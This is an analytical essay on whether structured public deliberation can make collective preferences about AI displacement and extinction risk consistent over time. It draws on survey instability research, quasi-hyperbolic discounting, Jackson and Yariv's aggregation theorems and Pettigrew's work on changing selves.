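# Can deliberation make public preferences about humanity's future consistent over time?

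## What it means for public preferences to be coherent over time

Public preferences are temporally coherent when they persist and people still want later what they planned earlier, unless something they learned in between explains the change. Much of the theory concerns individuals, such as someone who plans to save money but keeps putting it off. But the idea also applies to whole publics when a decision in one decade limits the choices of people in the next, as decisions about artificial intelligence may well do. The question is whether structured deliberation, in which ordinary people study and debate an issue before giving a view, can produce coherent public preferences about humanity's future.

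An opinion poll records what people think only at the time it is taken. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The poll covers five days of opinion, but the choices it might inform could last far longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes one way this could happen: companies automate to keep pace with each other, livelihoods come to depend on processes that nobody can easily unwind, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. This forecast could be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, a government that acts on the September poll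 is deciding for people in 2060 who can't undo the result, so it should know what kind of preferences the poll measured.

### Four meanings of "stability"

The simplest kind of stability is giving the same answer twice. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-way questions about policies and candidates twice within a single survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched sides, although nothing had happened to give them a reason. That is a lot, since people flipping coins would switch half the time. Respondents seem not to have noticed the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

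People who change their answers may still have opinions. Jenke and King think that choice has a random component. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p on each occasion, independently. The chance that two answers differ is then 2p(1 − p). If everyone were equally unsteady, a switching rate of 23% would correspond to a p of about 0.87, meaning a person with a definite leaning who gives the other answer about 13% of the time. On this model, the expected share choosing A is the same on both occasions, so the overall result can stay stable for years while nearly a quarter of respondents change their answers between any two polls.

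People can give stable answers to the same question over time and still answer differently when the wording changes. In *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, Morris (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that found 76% support for a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants but 45% support for "amnesty" for essentially the same people. The phrases may differ somewhat in meaning, since "amnesty" suggests forgiveness without conditions, but 31 points is a large gap for that difference to explain. Better wording would not stop people from changing their answers when asked the same question again. Jenke and King point out that putting the word "baby" into a question about abortion may push many people towards the pro-life answer, but it pushes them about as far the second time as the first. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) used nine panel data sets, which follow the same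 people over time, and found immigration attitudes remarkably stable through economic and political shocks once they allowed for measurement error, even though a change of phrase moved Morris's figures on immigration by 31 points.

Time consistency is a stricter demand than the two earlier tests. A plan that someone chooses today for a future date must still be their choice when the date arrives, if they have learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. She retires with nothing. She would still pass both earlier tests, because if she were asked every January whether she meant to save next year, she would say yes each time, however the question was worded.

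Coherence over time can also mean agreement between generations, where different people do the choosing. The public of 2026 might want human judges permanently, and the public of 2080, having grown up with AI judges, might not, without anyone having changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside the case of someone so fragmented over time that no lasting concern connects their earlier and later choices, because inconsistency may be inevitable in that case. A public over a century could be closer to that case than to the saver. How much the later public's values should count depends partly on reflective endorsement, which is whether people would hold those values after considering the facts, the opposing arguments and how they came to hold them. A group's preferences can also be inconsistent over time when each member's are consistent, purely because of how the group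 combines them. Millner and Heal (2018) analyse this problem in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*.

People can change their minds for a reason and still be coherent. A voter might oppose AI diagnosis in 2026 and welcome it in 2036, after ten years of good trial results. Coherence is harder to judge when an event makes a known danger vivid. In a discussion of AI polling in the magazine The Argument, one speaker recalled that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, had always been unpopular, but that polls gave little idea of how badly Republicans would suffer until it happened. Voters may have learned something about the consequences, or they may only have begun to consider what they could have known all along, which would make their earlier calm look less like a considered view. It is hard to tell which happened from the poll numbers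 alone.

### Present bias in one person

The standard model of the saver's problem has two parameters. The discount factor, δ, reduces a benefit's value for each year of delay. Present bias, β, reduces the value of every future benefit once more, however long the delay. A benefit of size x is worth x today if it comes today, and βδᵗx if it comes in t years.

A person who has no steady discounting (δ = 1) but multiplies the value of everything later than now by 0.7 will take 100 now over 120 next year, because the 120 is worth only 84 to them today. Offered 100 in ten years or 120 in eleven, the same person compares 70 with 84 and prefers to wait for the 120. After ten years, the choice is between 100 now and 120 next year, so the person reverses their earlier preference and takes the 100.

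| When the person chooses | Value of 100 in year ten | Value of 120 in year eleven | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 84 | 120 |
| Year nine | 70 | 84 | 120 |
| Year ten | 100 | 84 | 100 |

A preference reversal like this is a switch to the smaller, earlier benefit only because it has come close. Impatience alone doesn't produce it. Someone with β = 1 and a low δ of 0.8 cares very little about the future but is consistent. They value next year's 120 at 96, so they take 100 now. They also prefer 100 in year ten to 120 in year eleven, because today they value the first at 10.7 and the second at 10.3.

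A β of 0.7 is on the low side but within the range researchers find for non-monetary rewards. With these payoffs, the preference reverses only if β is below 100/120, or about 0.83. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which pools 86 studies, puts β at 0.938 for money, and at that value the person would always wait for the 120. For non-monetary rewards the estimate is 0.750, with a confidence interval from 0.643 to 0.857, and at that estimate the preference would reverse.

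The person in the example could state both preferences on the same afternoon (100 now over 120 next year, and 120 in eleven years over 100 in ten) without contradiction, and might still keep to the plan. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two rewards depends only on the gap between their dates, not on how far away both are. They are time invariant if, in ten years, the person will feel about "now" and "next year" just as they do today. The third property is time consistency, and any two of the three imply the other. A survey that records both answers shows only a failure of stationarity. To predict that the person will abandon the plan in year ten, one must also assume that their preference for immediate rewards will be the same then as it is now.

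Halevy tested that assumption on economics students in British Columbia. They chose between $100 and various sums a week later, first with the $100 available immediately and then with it four weeks away. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. Of 117 students, 48% made exactly the same choice as before, and about 60% came within a dollar of it. Fifteen students violated stationarity on the first day but later kept to their plan, while 25 satisfied it on the first day but later changed their choice. A one-day test would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117, about a third. A result about undergraduates choosing over $100 and a month may not extend to institutions and decades. But if answers from a single day predict choices four weeks later so poorly, there is little reason to trust them over fourteen years.

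A voter could be in the same position as the student. In 2026 she thinks about 2040, when her country could let AI systems run its ministries and courts. Doing so would bring a burst of growth that year, worth 100 to her. Keeping humans in charge would bring benefits worth 120, but only from 2041. In 2026 she discounts these to 70 and 84, so she supports a law that protects human control of institutions from 2040 onwards. She supports it in every poll until 2039. In 2040 the growth is worth 100 to her and the protection is still worth 84, so she wants the law repealed.

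Real voters do face something like this trade-off. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same September poll, most adults also rated growing the economy as highly important, and about half rated technological innovation that way. Economists who study policy know this problem well. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* defines a policy as time consistent if a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to renege. A constitutional lock would limit the opportunity. Deliberation would have to reduce the incentive, by giving the voter of 2026 a preference that she still has in 2040. This is hard to check because by 2040 she will have new information as well as new temptations. If AI systems have turned out to be better and fairer administrators than anyone expected, her change of mind may be a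 good one.

### Displacement from work, control and existence

Human displacement means AI taking over from humans, and it comes in three degrees. The most familiar is displacement from work, in which AI does the jobs and people no longer earn a living from them. This can be painful but still leave people with votes, courts and governments through which to respond.

Displacement from control means that institutions no longer depend on human decisions or answer to human wishes. The first degree may lead to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people's participation, and that once machines supply it more cheaply, the feedback that kept institutions serving people begins to break down, even if no AI plots to bring this about. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a government funded by taxes on AI capital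 would have less reason to look after its citizens, just as one funded by oil has less reason to look after its workers. The paper overstates the comparison by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

A public can drift into an outcome it doesn't want even without present bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference, but he can never permanently go back down. He always prefers to take the next step, yet he also always prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. He ends up in agony even though his preferences never change. Stable opinion likewise won't protect a society that hands over its offices one at a time, with a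 small gain at each step and no easy way back.

Displacement from existence means that humans die out or give way to AI as a species. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The tests of coherence cannot be applied after extinction because nobody is left to disagree with the choice, whereas a later public can regret a choice that led to displacement from work or from control.

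### Three ways of deliberating

Future Design is a Japanese method, dating from the early 2010s, in which participants imagine travelling without ageing to a stated year decades from now and deliberate as an imaginary future generation. They describe the society they want and then write what Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, calls a "future history", the path from the present to that society. Most economic design takes people's preferences as fixed and arranges incentives around them, whereas Saijo aims to change the preferences. According to the United Nations University, participants tend to find more common ground this way than when they discuss the same possibilities as their present selves. Experiments that compare groups with and without the exercise can show whether the change of viewpoint alters choices, but not what people in 2060 will want, because all the participants live now.

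A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing and join moderated small-group discussions, usually over a weekend and with experts available to answer questions. Researchers usually compare the participants with a control group that did not deliberate. This comparison is essential because 23% of people switch answers for no reason, so some participants would have changed sides anyway. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making*, a review of the field, cites studies in which changes of opinion after deliberation lasted six to nine months. It also warns that null results may have gone unpublished and that many studies can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. Follow-ups at six to nine months measure persistence, which is how well the views people hold just after deliberation last. A view can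 persist without being time consistent, since the retirement saver could still intend to save nine months later and fail to do so when the time came.

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, and the members hear evidence over several sessions and agree on recommendations. Rethink Priorities describes a strong version, in which a proposal goes straight to the ballot unless the legislature blocks it, and gives British Columbia's 2004 assembly as an example. Most deliberative bodies have had no direct part in the final decision. Their samples are rarely statistically representative, because people can decline to take part. Because an assembly produces an agreed text, researchers can see whether a mixed group of lay people can settle on a long-term policy, and whether governments and voters stand by it years later. They can learn much less about whether the members still hold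 the view, unless someone asks them again.

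## Why consistent individuals can form an inconsistent public

A public can keep changing its mind even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose two people must choose together between a shared benefit of 10 now and a shared benefit of 12 one period later. One has a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the other has 0.5, and neither has any present bias. The patient person values the 12 at 11.4 and wants to wait, while the impatient person values it at 6 and wants the 10. Each would make the same choice if both benefits were ten periods further away, because their discount factors are constant and only the gap between the dates matters to them.

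Suppose the pair averages what each option is worth to them. The 12 has an average value of 12 × 0.725 = 8.7, so they take the 10. When both benefits are ten periods further away, the patient person still values the earlier one at about 60% of its full value, but the impatient person values it at a thousandth. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the patient person's valuation. Waiting one more period reduces the average value by about 5%, which makes the 12 equivalent to 12 × 0.949 = 11.4 in period ten, so the pair plans to wait. They keep to this plan until one period before the date, when they switch to the 10.

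Neither person has reversed a preference, but an economist who saw only the averages would conclude that the pair had a present bias and might recommend a remedy for weak willpower that neither needs.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that no formula for combining people's wishes is better than averaging, under some fairly mild assumptions. They assume that everyone shares one stream of benefits over time, such as public spending, or can at least tell how much they would gain from it. They also assume that each person discounts at their own constant rate, and that some smooth formula scores every possible stream, with the public preferring the stream that has the higher score.

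Jackson and Yariv then require the formula to meet two conditions. It must be Pareto-efficient, which here means that if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the public. It must also be time-consistent, which here means that the ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, and that periods in which the streams are identical don't affect the ranking. If people's discount factors all differ, only dictatorial formulas meet both conditions. Under such a formula, the public's ranking always matches that of one member, whatever the others want, though this "dictator" needn't hold any power.

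The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a formula consistent in this sense must discount at a single constant rate. So the public needs a discount factor of its own. It can't be higher than everyone's, or the public would sometimes put off a benefit that every member wants now, and it can't be lower than everyone's for the opposite reason. A factor in between, such as 0.725 for the pair above, can lead the public to reject a policy that both people want. Suppose a policy gives them 10 now, takes away 29 next period and gives them 20 the period after. The patient person values it at 10 − 27.55 + 18.05 = 0.5. The impatient person values it at 10 − 14.5 + 5, which is also 0.5. Both want it, the patient person mostly for the late gain and the impatient person mostly for the early one. A public with a discount factor of 0.725 values it at 10 −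 21.025 + 10.5125 = −0.5125 and turns it down.

Jackson and Yariv show how to build a policy like this against any compromise discount factor that no member has. The public must therefore use one member's discount factor and, by a similar argument, that same member's valuation of benefits.

This proof only works with at least three periods. If the pair are only choosing when a single benefit arrives, as in the choice between 10 and 12, they could fix their joint factor at 0.725 and never reverse their choice. Few real policies are that simple. Automating a country's public services would bring gains and losses in different decades, and a fixed compromise can then reject a policy that everybody wants.

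Jackson and Yariv also prove that when a public averages its members' preferences, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias. Patient members have more influence on the average the further away a choice is, so the group is more patient about the distant future than about today. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit t periods away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve psychologists have long used to describe impulsive individuals. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) finds that a planner who sets a company's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates also becomes time-inconsistent, even with a plain weighted average.

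### Why a vote doesn't settle it

A public could vote instead of using a formula. Suppose three voters choose between plans that bring different benefits in each of three decades. One voter cares only about the present decade, one halves the value of a benefit for each decade of delay, and one counts all decades equally. These discount factors (0, 0.5 and 1) are extreme, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

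| Plan | Benefits by decade | Value to the voter with 0 | Value to the voter with 0.5 | Value to the voter with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. Majority preference runs in a circle (it is intransitive), so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the chair starts with A against B and puts the winner up against C, the group adopts C. If the chair starts with C against A, the group adopts B.

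Jackson and Yariv show that such circles exist whenever there are at least three voters and no majority shares the same discount factor. In simple models of elections the median voter decides the outcome, but here the voter with the middle discount factor wants A and can lose to either of the others. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the result for non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

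The circle requires plans that move benefits in more than one direction, as B does by taking from the middle decade and giving to both ends. Jackson and Yariv find that the problem goes away if every option on the ballot only shifts benefits later, or only earlier. An assembly that votes on one question, such as whether to delay automating the courts by ten years, could therefore be less prone to the circle than one that chooses between complete programmes. Deliberation might also help by getting voters to agree on what the question is about, even if they still disagree on the answer.

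### Choosing on behalf of others

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested whether people who choose for a group behave as the theory predicts. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, each acted as a "social planner" who chose between payments for groups of three. Instead of making anyone wait, Jackson and Yariv used tokens of different colours to represent different periods and gave each group member an exchange rate that reproduced a chosen discount factor. Most planners saw only what each member would receive after discounting, but planners in extra sessions who saw the tokens themselves made much the same choices.

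In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. An immediate payment was worth 105 to each, and a larger, later one was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. The immediate payment therefore had the higher total, 210 against 176. When both payments were delayed by one period, the earlier one was worth 21 to the impatient member and 95 to the patient one, and the later one was worth 6 and 130. The later payment then had the higher total, 136 against 116. More than a third of planners switched from the earlier payment to the later one when both were delayed. Across all choices of this kind, 75% of the 60 planners were present-biased and only one was consistent. The rest leaned toward future bias or showed no clear pattern.

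These people weren't giving in to temptation, since none of the money was for them and they had nothing to wait for. Just under a third behaved as if they wanted the largest total, and the others also cared about how equal the members' outcomes were. Anyone who chooses by the total will switch. The experiment shows that people weigh others' interests in roughly the way that leads to inconsistent choices, but it doesn't show what a planner would do after years had passed.

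Millner and Heal make that objection and call for tests that let time pass between choices. Jackson and Yariv only compared choices made in one sitting, and that kind of test misclassified about a third of Halevy's students. Under 2% of planners treated near and distant choices alike, so more than 98% treated them differently, but the share who would have abandoned a plan could be much lower.

### Convergence

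The theorem applies only where people discount the future differently, and they clearly do. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country. Deliberation could help by making people's levels of patience more similar.

Suppose a weekend of discussion raises the impatient person's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.8. The pair's average for the next period rises to 0.875, which makes the 12 worth 10.5, so they wait even when the 10 is available immediately. They also still prefer to wait when both benefits are ten periods off, so this reversal has disappeared, although the impatient person would still rather have the 10. A choice between 10 and 11.2 does produce a reversal. When the 10 is immediate, the 11.2 is worth 9.8 and they take the 10.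 When the 10 is ten periods away, the 11.2 is worth 11.2 × 0.927 = 10.4 at the time the 10 arrives, and they plan to wait.

Convergence therefore reduces the inconsistency but doesn't remove it. Before the discussion, the pair would choose differently between 10 and a later benefit now than ten periods ahead if the later benefit was between about 10.5 and 13.8. Afterwards, that range is only about 10.8 to 11.4, a fifth as wide. But if the discussion had instead raised the patient person from 0.95 to 0.99 and left the other at 0.5, the range would have been 10.1 to 13.4, slightly wider than before. A deliberation that mainly persuades people who were already patient can make a public more patient on average without making it more consistent. To show whether deliberation improved consistency, researchers need to report the spread of views as well as the average.

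In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) followed people's choices over time, as Millner and Heal ask. In three sessions, four weeks apart, 60 people in Rennes chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, both alone and in fixed groups of five. Each group held four straw polls, in which members saw each other's answers anonymously, and then took a vote in which the median answer bound everyone. People deciding alone were patient in 42% of decisions, meaning that they wouldn't accept any less money to get it four weeks sooner. Groups were patient in 81%, and their choices showed no significant inconsistency over the eight weeks. The choices of a simulated planner who added up the members' own answers did show significant inconsistency.

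This is encouraging, but the groups may have become consistent by following some members and disregarding the rest, which the theorem allows. Most group decisions matched their own preferences for 78% of the participants who were patient when alone, and for none of the impatient ones. Members exchanged only numbers, not arguments, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues suspect a bandwagon effect. If so, votes converged much more than preferences, and the impatient members might have gone back to their old view once they voted in a different group. The stakes were also small, at €500 split five ways. Impatient people would have much more reason to hold out in a vote on whether AI systems should run the courts.

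Deliberation looks unlikely to produce full agreement on questions about the distant future. *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015) cites a survey in which economists who specialise in discounting the benefits of public projects recommended widely different rates, even though they know the arguments on every side. They may disagree because part of the question is ethical, in which case better briefing materials won't bring a random sample of citizens to one answer.

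### Commitment

A public that can't agree on how much to discount might still stick to a plan. Millner and Heal accept that its preferences can't be stationary, meaning it can't treat near and distant choices alike. But it needs to give up only one of Halevy's other two properties, time invariance and time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's definition assumes time invariance, because it requires the public to apply the same formula at every date. If the formula can change with the date, the public can stick to its plans. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) accepts this way around the theorem, but adds that governments can be inconsistent simply because different parties take turns in power.

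Under the change Millner and Heal propose, each person's weight at date t must be proportional to their starting weight multiplied by their discount factor to the power t. People who discounted the future heavily at the start then have less and less influence over time.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million in the first year and earns $6 million a year after that. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and would expand immediately. Bob has a discount factor of 1/3 and never would. The plan with the highest total value is to wait two years and then expand. Whoever carries out this plan (in the paper, an AI agent acting for both owners) has to count the years, because the hotel looks the same after two years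 as it did at the start.

If Alice and Bob lose track of how many years have passed and work out the best plan afresh each year with equal weights, they will decide each time to wait two more years, so they never expand. They end up like the saver who always means to start next year, although neither of them procrastinates. Under Millner and Heal's rule, Alice's interests count four times as much as Bob's after two years. With those weights, the best choice is to expand immediately, as they had planned.

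A public could put off a safeguard against displacement in the same way. A law might impose burdens at first and protect people's control of institutions later. Each year, the option with the highest total value might be to start the law in two years. Annual polls would then show steady support for starting it in two years, but it would never start.

Under commitment, some people lose most of their say. For the pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5, the rule gives the patient person about 613 times the impatient person's weight by period ten. Pakhnin describes an extreme version, in which people divide up private consumption instead of sharing it. In any efficient plan, everyone except the most patient person eventually starves, or comes close to it. Partial convergence makes commitment much less harsh. If deliberation has already raised the impatient person's discount factor to 0.8,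 the patient person has only 5.6 times their weight in period ten, and the impatient person keeps about 15% of the say. A public can therefore combine convergence with commitment, and some convergence makes commitment easier to accept.

Millner and Heal defend reducing someone's say in this way as fair, using a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A planner who applied the same formula again, ignoring the past, would give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already had her money. Bob is in a similar position, since he got two years of the delay he wanted. But the argument works only if impatient people did get something early. Someone who lost a vote in 2026, got nothing for it and has less say in 2040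 could reasonably object.

The twins are also the same two people throughout. In Millner and Heal's contrasting case, a country finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Some citizens care a lot about later generations and some care little. Millner and Heal argue that each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so time invariance is the more realistic assumption and time consistency must be given up. Adding up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who will ever live would produce a consistent plan, but living citizens would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter, which is a lot to ask of a voter or a citizens' assembly.

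This affects the three degrees of displacement differently. A ten-year plan to protect people's jobs mostly concerns people who are alive both when it starts and when it ends, so those who benefited early can fairly have less say later. A plan to keep humans in control of institutions for a century has to bind people who had no part in agreeing to it. With extinction, the only inconsistency to worry about is that the public might drop a precaution beforehand that it had meant to keep.

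One less demanding option is Pakhnin's "sophisticated" planner, who predicts what later decision-makers will want and picks the best plan they will actually follow. Another, suggested in *time consistent institutional design*, is to lower the standard a plan has to meet. A plan that isn't the best available at any date can still be undominated at every date, so a public might keep to it without ever thinking it ideal. For deliberation, this would mean asking people which arrangements they could accept in 2040, as well as which they prefer now.

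### Extinction risk as a discount rate

People may also discount the future because they doubt that anyone will be around to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) analyzes how this doubt affects their choices. Suppose the risk of human extinction is M in every period. A benefit worth u in period t arrives only if humanity survives until then, which has probability (1 − M)ᵗ, so its expected value is (1 − M)ᵗu. Someone who isn't impatient at all would therefore value the benefit as if they had a discount factor of 1 − M.

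Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of ordinary death matters less to people who care about their descendants. A selfish person who faces an extinction risk M and a separate risk m of dying in each period has a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), and doesn't care which risk kills them. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can disregard m, provided that births replace deaths, because someone in the family will still benefit. They can't disregard M, because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit.

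If life is worth u every year, the population is steady, and the risk of extinction is M a year, the whole future is worth u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u and so on, which adds up to u/M. The future is then worth 100 years of life as it is now if the risk is 1% a year, and 50 years if it is 2%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more people acknowledge the risk of extinction, the less they will care about the future, and the less reason they will have to invest in preventing it.

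We can test this by calculating what different kinds of prevention are worth in their model, in years of present life. In the last row below, we depart from the model by assuming that the danger lasts 30 years and the risk then falls permanently to 0.1% a year.

| Prevention | Worth if the risk is 1% a year | Worth if the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the yearly risk by 0.1 points, permanently | 11.1 | 2.6 |
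| Remove all risk for one year | 1 | 1 |
| Cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, permanently | 900 | 950 |
| Remove all risk for one year, if the danger lasts 30 years | 7.7 | 11.6 |

The paradox holds in the top row but fails in the other three. A small permanent cut in risk is worth less when the remaining risk is high, because something else will probably kill everyone anyway. Removing one year's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because the higher chance of saving the future exactly offsets that future's lower value. Making the world safe is worth slightly more when the world starts out more dangerous. If the danger is temporary, as some people expect the transition to advanced AI to be, a higher risk makes each safe year more valuable.

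The paradox also can't hold for people who don't yet acknowledge any risk. Growiec and Prettner think that governments currently behave as if M were about zero. Someone who believes M is about zero has no reason to spend anything on preventing extinction, so acknowledging the risk can only increase their willingness to pay. Growiec and Prettner do make an exception for people who believe that an intervention would lower the risk. But nobody would pay for prevention they thought was useless, so the exception covers most of the cases that the paradox is supposed to explain.

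Their argument is stronger for other kinds of long-term investment. Someone who thinks humanity may not survive the century has less reason to care who runs the courts in 2080, or whether people will still have jobs then. Opening a deliberation about displacement with extinction might therefore weaken people's concern about work and control. Briefing materials that described what could reduce the risk, and by how much, would at least let participants see which row of the table applied to them.

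Disagreement about the risk of extinction can also make a public inconsistent. Suppose two people have no impatience, but one puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 10%. Their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.9, so Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies. If they average their valuations, they prefer a benefit of 10 now to one of 10.5 next year, but they prefer 10.5 in eleven years to 10 in ten years. Deliberation is more likely to help here than when people differ in impatience, because the two disagree about a fact and evidence might bring them closer.

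Time will also bring some evidence. Humanity's survival for ten years would be about 2.6 times as likely on the 1% estimate as on the other, so a public that had trusted both equally should then give the 1% estimate 2.6 times the weight of the other. Millner and Heal's rule prescribes exactly these weights, and with them the pair would keep to its plan. Here the rule reduces people's influence only because events have counted against their forecast. Survival can't count against impatience, because impatience isn't a forecast. Organizers of deliberations should therefore ask people who discount the future whether they doubt that it will come or just want things sooner.

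## Whether later generations' changed values should count

The voter who supports a law for fourteen years and then wants it repealed still cares about the same things. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, likewise assumes that what people value stays fixed and only its distance from them in time changes.

Displacement would probably change people's values as well. Suppose the public of 2026 rejects AI judges, governments introduce them anyway, and by 2080 AI judges have heard almost every case for forty years. Most people in 2080 have never met a human judge and find the idea of one a little frightening. They accept AI courts without breaking any plan, because they never made one. A government in 2026 that can foresee this has to decide whether their acceptance counts in favour of AI courts.

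The public of 2026 could try to bind later publics in advance. Strotz's paper opens with the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz calls this precommitment. Examples in Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) show that binding is easiest to defend when people later return to their original preference. In one, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media at 1 p.m., wants thirty once they have logged on, and by 1:31 wishes they had stopped after five. An app that cuts them off serves both the earlier and later selves. In another, someone adopts a child, comes to put the child before everything else, and doesn't change back. Similarly, if people come to accept AI courts and that acceptance lasts, no later public will be glad that the public of 2026 bound it.

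### Choosing for people whose values will change

The economist John Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy", which de Vita describes as immensely influential in *Individual preferences and social justice*, makes a person's own preferences the final standard of what is good for them. Harsanyi counted the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This discounts support for AI courts that depends on false statistics about their error rate. It doesn't settle whose preferences should count if the publics of 2026 and 2080 have the same facts, reason equally well and want different things.

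De Vita argues that preferences are the wrong standard and wants a measure of wellbeing that doesn't depend on them. Contented people with no power over their government could still be badly off by that measure. But someone has to choose the measure, and anyone choosing it in 2026 would rely on the values of that time.

Another option is to ask which values people would prefer to have. Pettigrew points out that these preferences tend to change along with people's values. For example, a person who wanted to remain someone who puts friends first is glad, after adopting a child, to be someone who puts the child first.

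Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of selves living at different times. The value that one self places on a whole life is a "local utility". The "global utility" of an option, which should guide the decision, is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves who would exist if the person chose it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017) illustrates this with Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, which would frustrate her as she is now. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so she expects to like conformity more if she joins.

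| | Value to Aneri now | Value to her later, if she joins the police | Value to her later, if she works in conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose Aneri gives her present self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w. Becoming a police officer is worth 3w + 10(1 − w), and becoming a conservation officer is worth 5 whatever the weights. The police job is better if w is below 5/7, or about 71%. With equal weights, it is worth 6.5.

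The public of 2026 is in a similar position if it expects AI courts to produce people who like AI courts. Pettigrew thinks we should give some weight to the values of every later self, unless those values are morally abhorrent, and perhaps more weight to the selves the decision affects most. By analogy, the values of people in 2080 should get a good deal of weight, since they would live under the courts.

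The problem with counting changed values is that each option gets credit for the enthusiasm it would create. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) describes someone who values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but who would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Staying child-free would score higher only if they gave their present self more than about 97% of the weight. Pettigrew gives that self three-quarters, so adopting scores 38 and staying child-free scores 12, and he concludes that a government could legitimately nudge the person into adopting. Earlier in the paper, he called this verdict wrong. It may be acceptable for parenthood, where the love is real and the child benefits. But applying the same method to public preferences would favor any institution that could make people adore it.

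The possibility that humans are replaced creates a further problem, because the options differ in who would exist to value them. Pettigrew's weights always add up to 1, and he admits that this assumption becomes doubtful when possible histories contain different numbers of selves. If only humans count, a future without humans has no later selves, so the present generation's opinion decides everything. If AI successors count too, there could be vast numbers of them, and whoever built them could skew an average over everyone who would exist by designing them to approve of having replaced us.

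### Being glad afterwards

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular with governments, proposed testing them by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". On this test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it influenced would later be glad of it, after thinking it over with full information. In a 2021 paper, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting. He comes to love the child, and when officials reveal everything they did, he is glad they did it, so the nudge passes the test.

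In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she went ahead. But that future gladness is a poor reason to go ahead. The people of 2080 would be attached to their society in much the same way. Some wouldn't exist without it, and all would have friends, habits and memories that belong to it.

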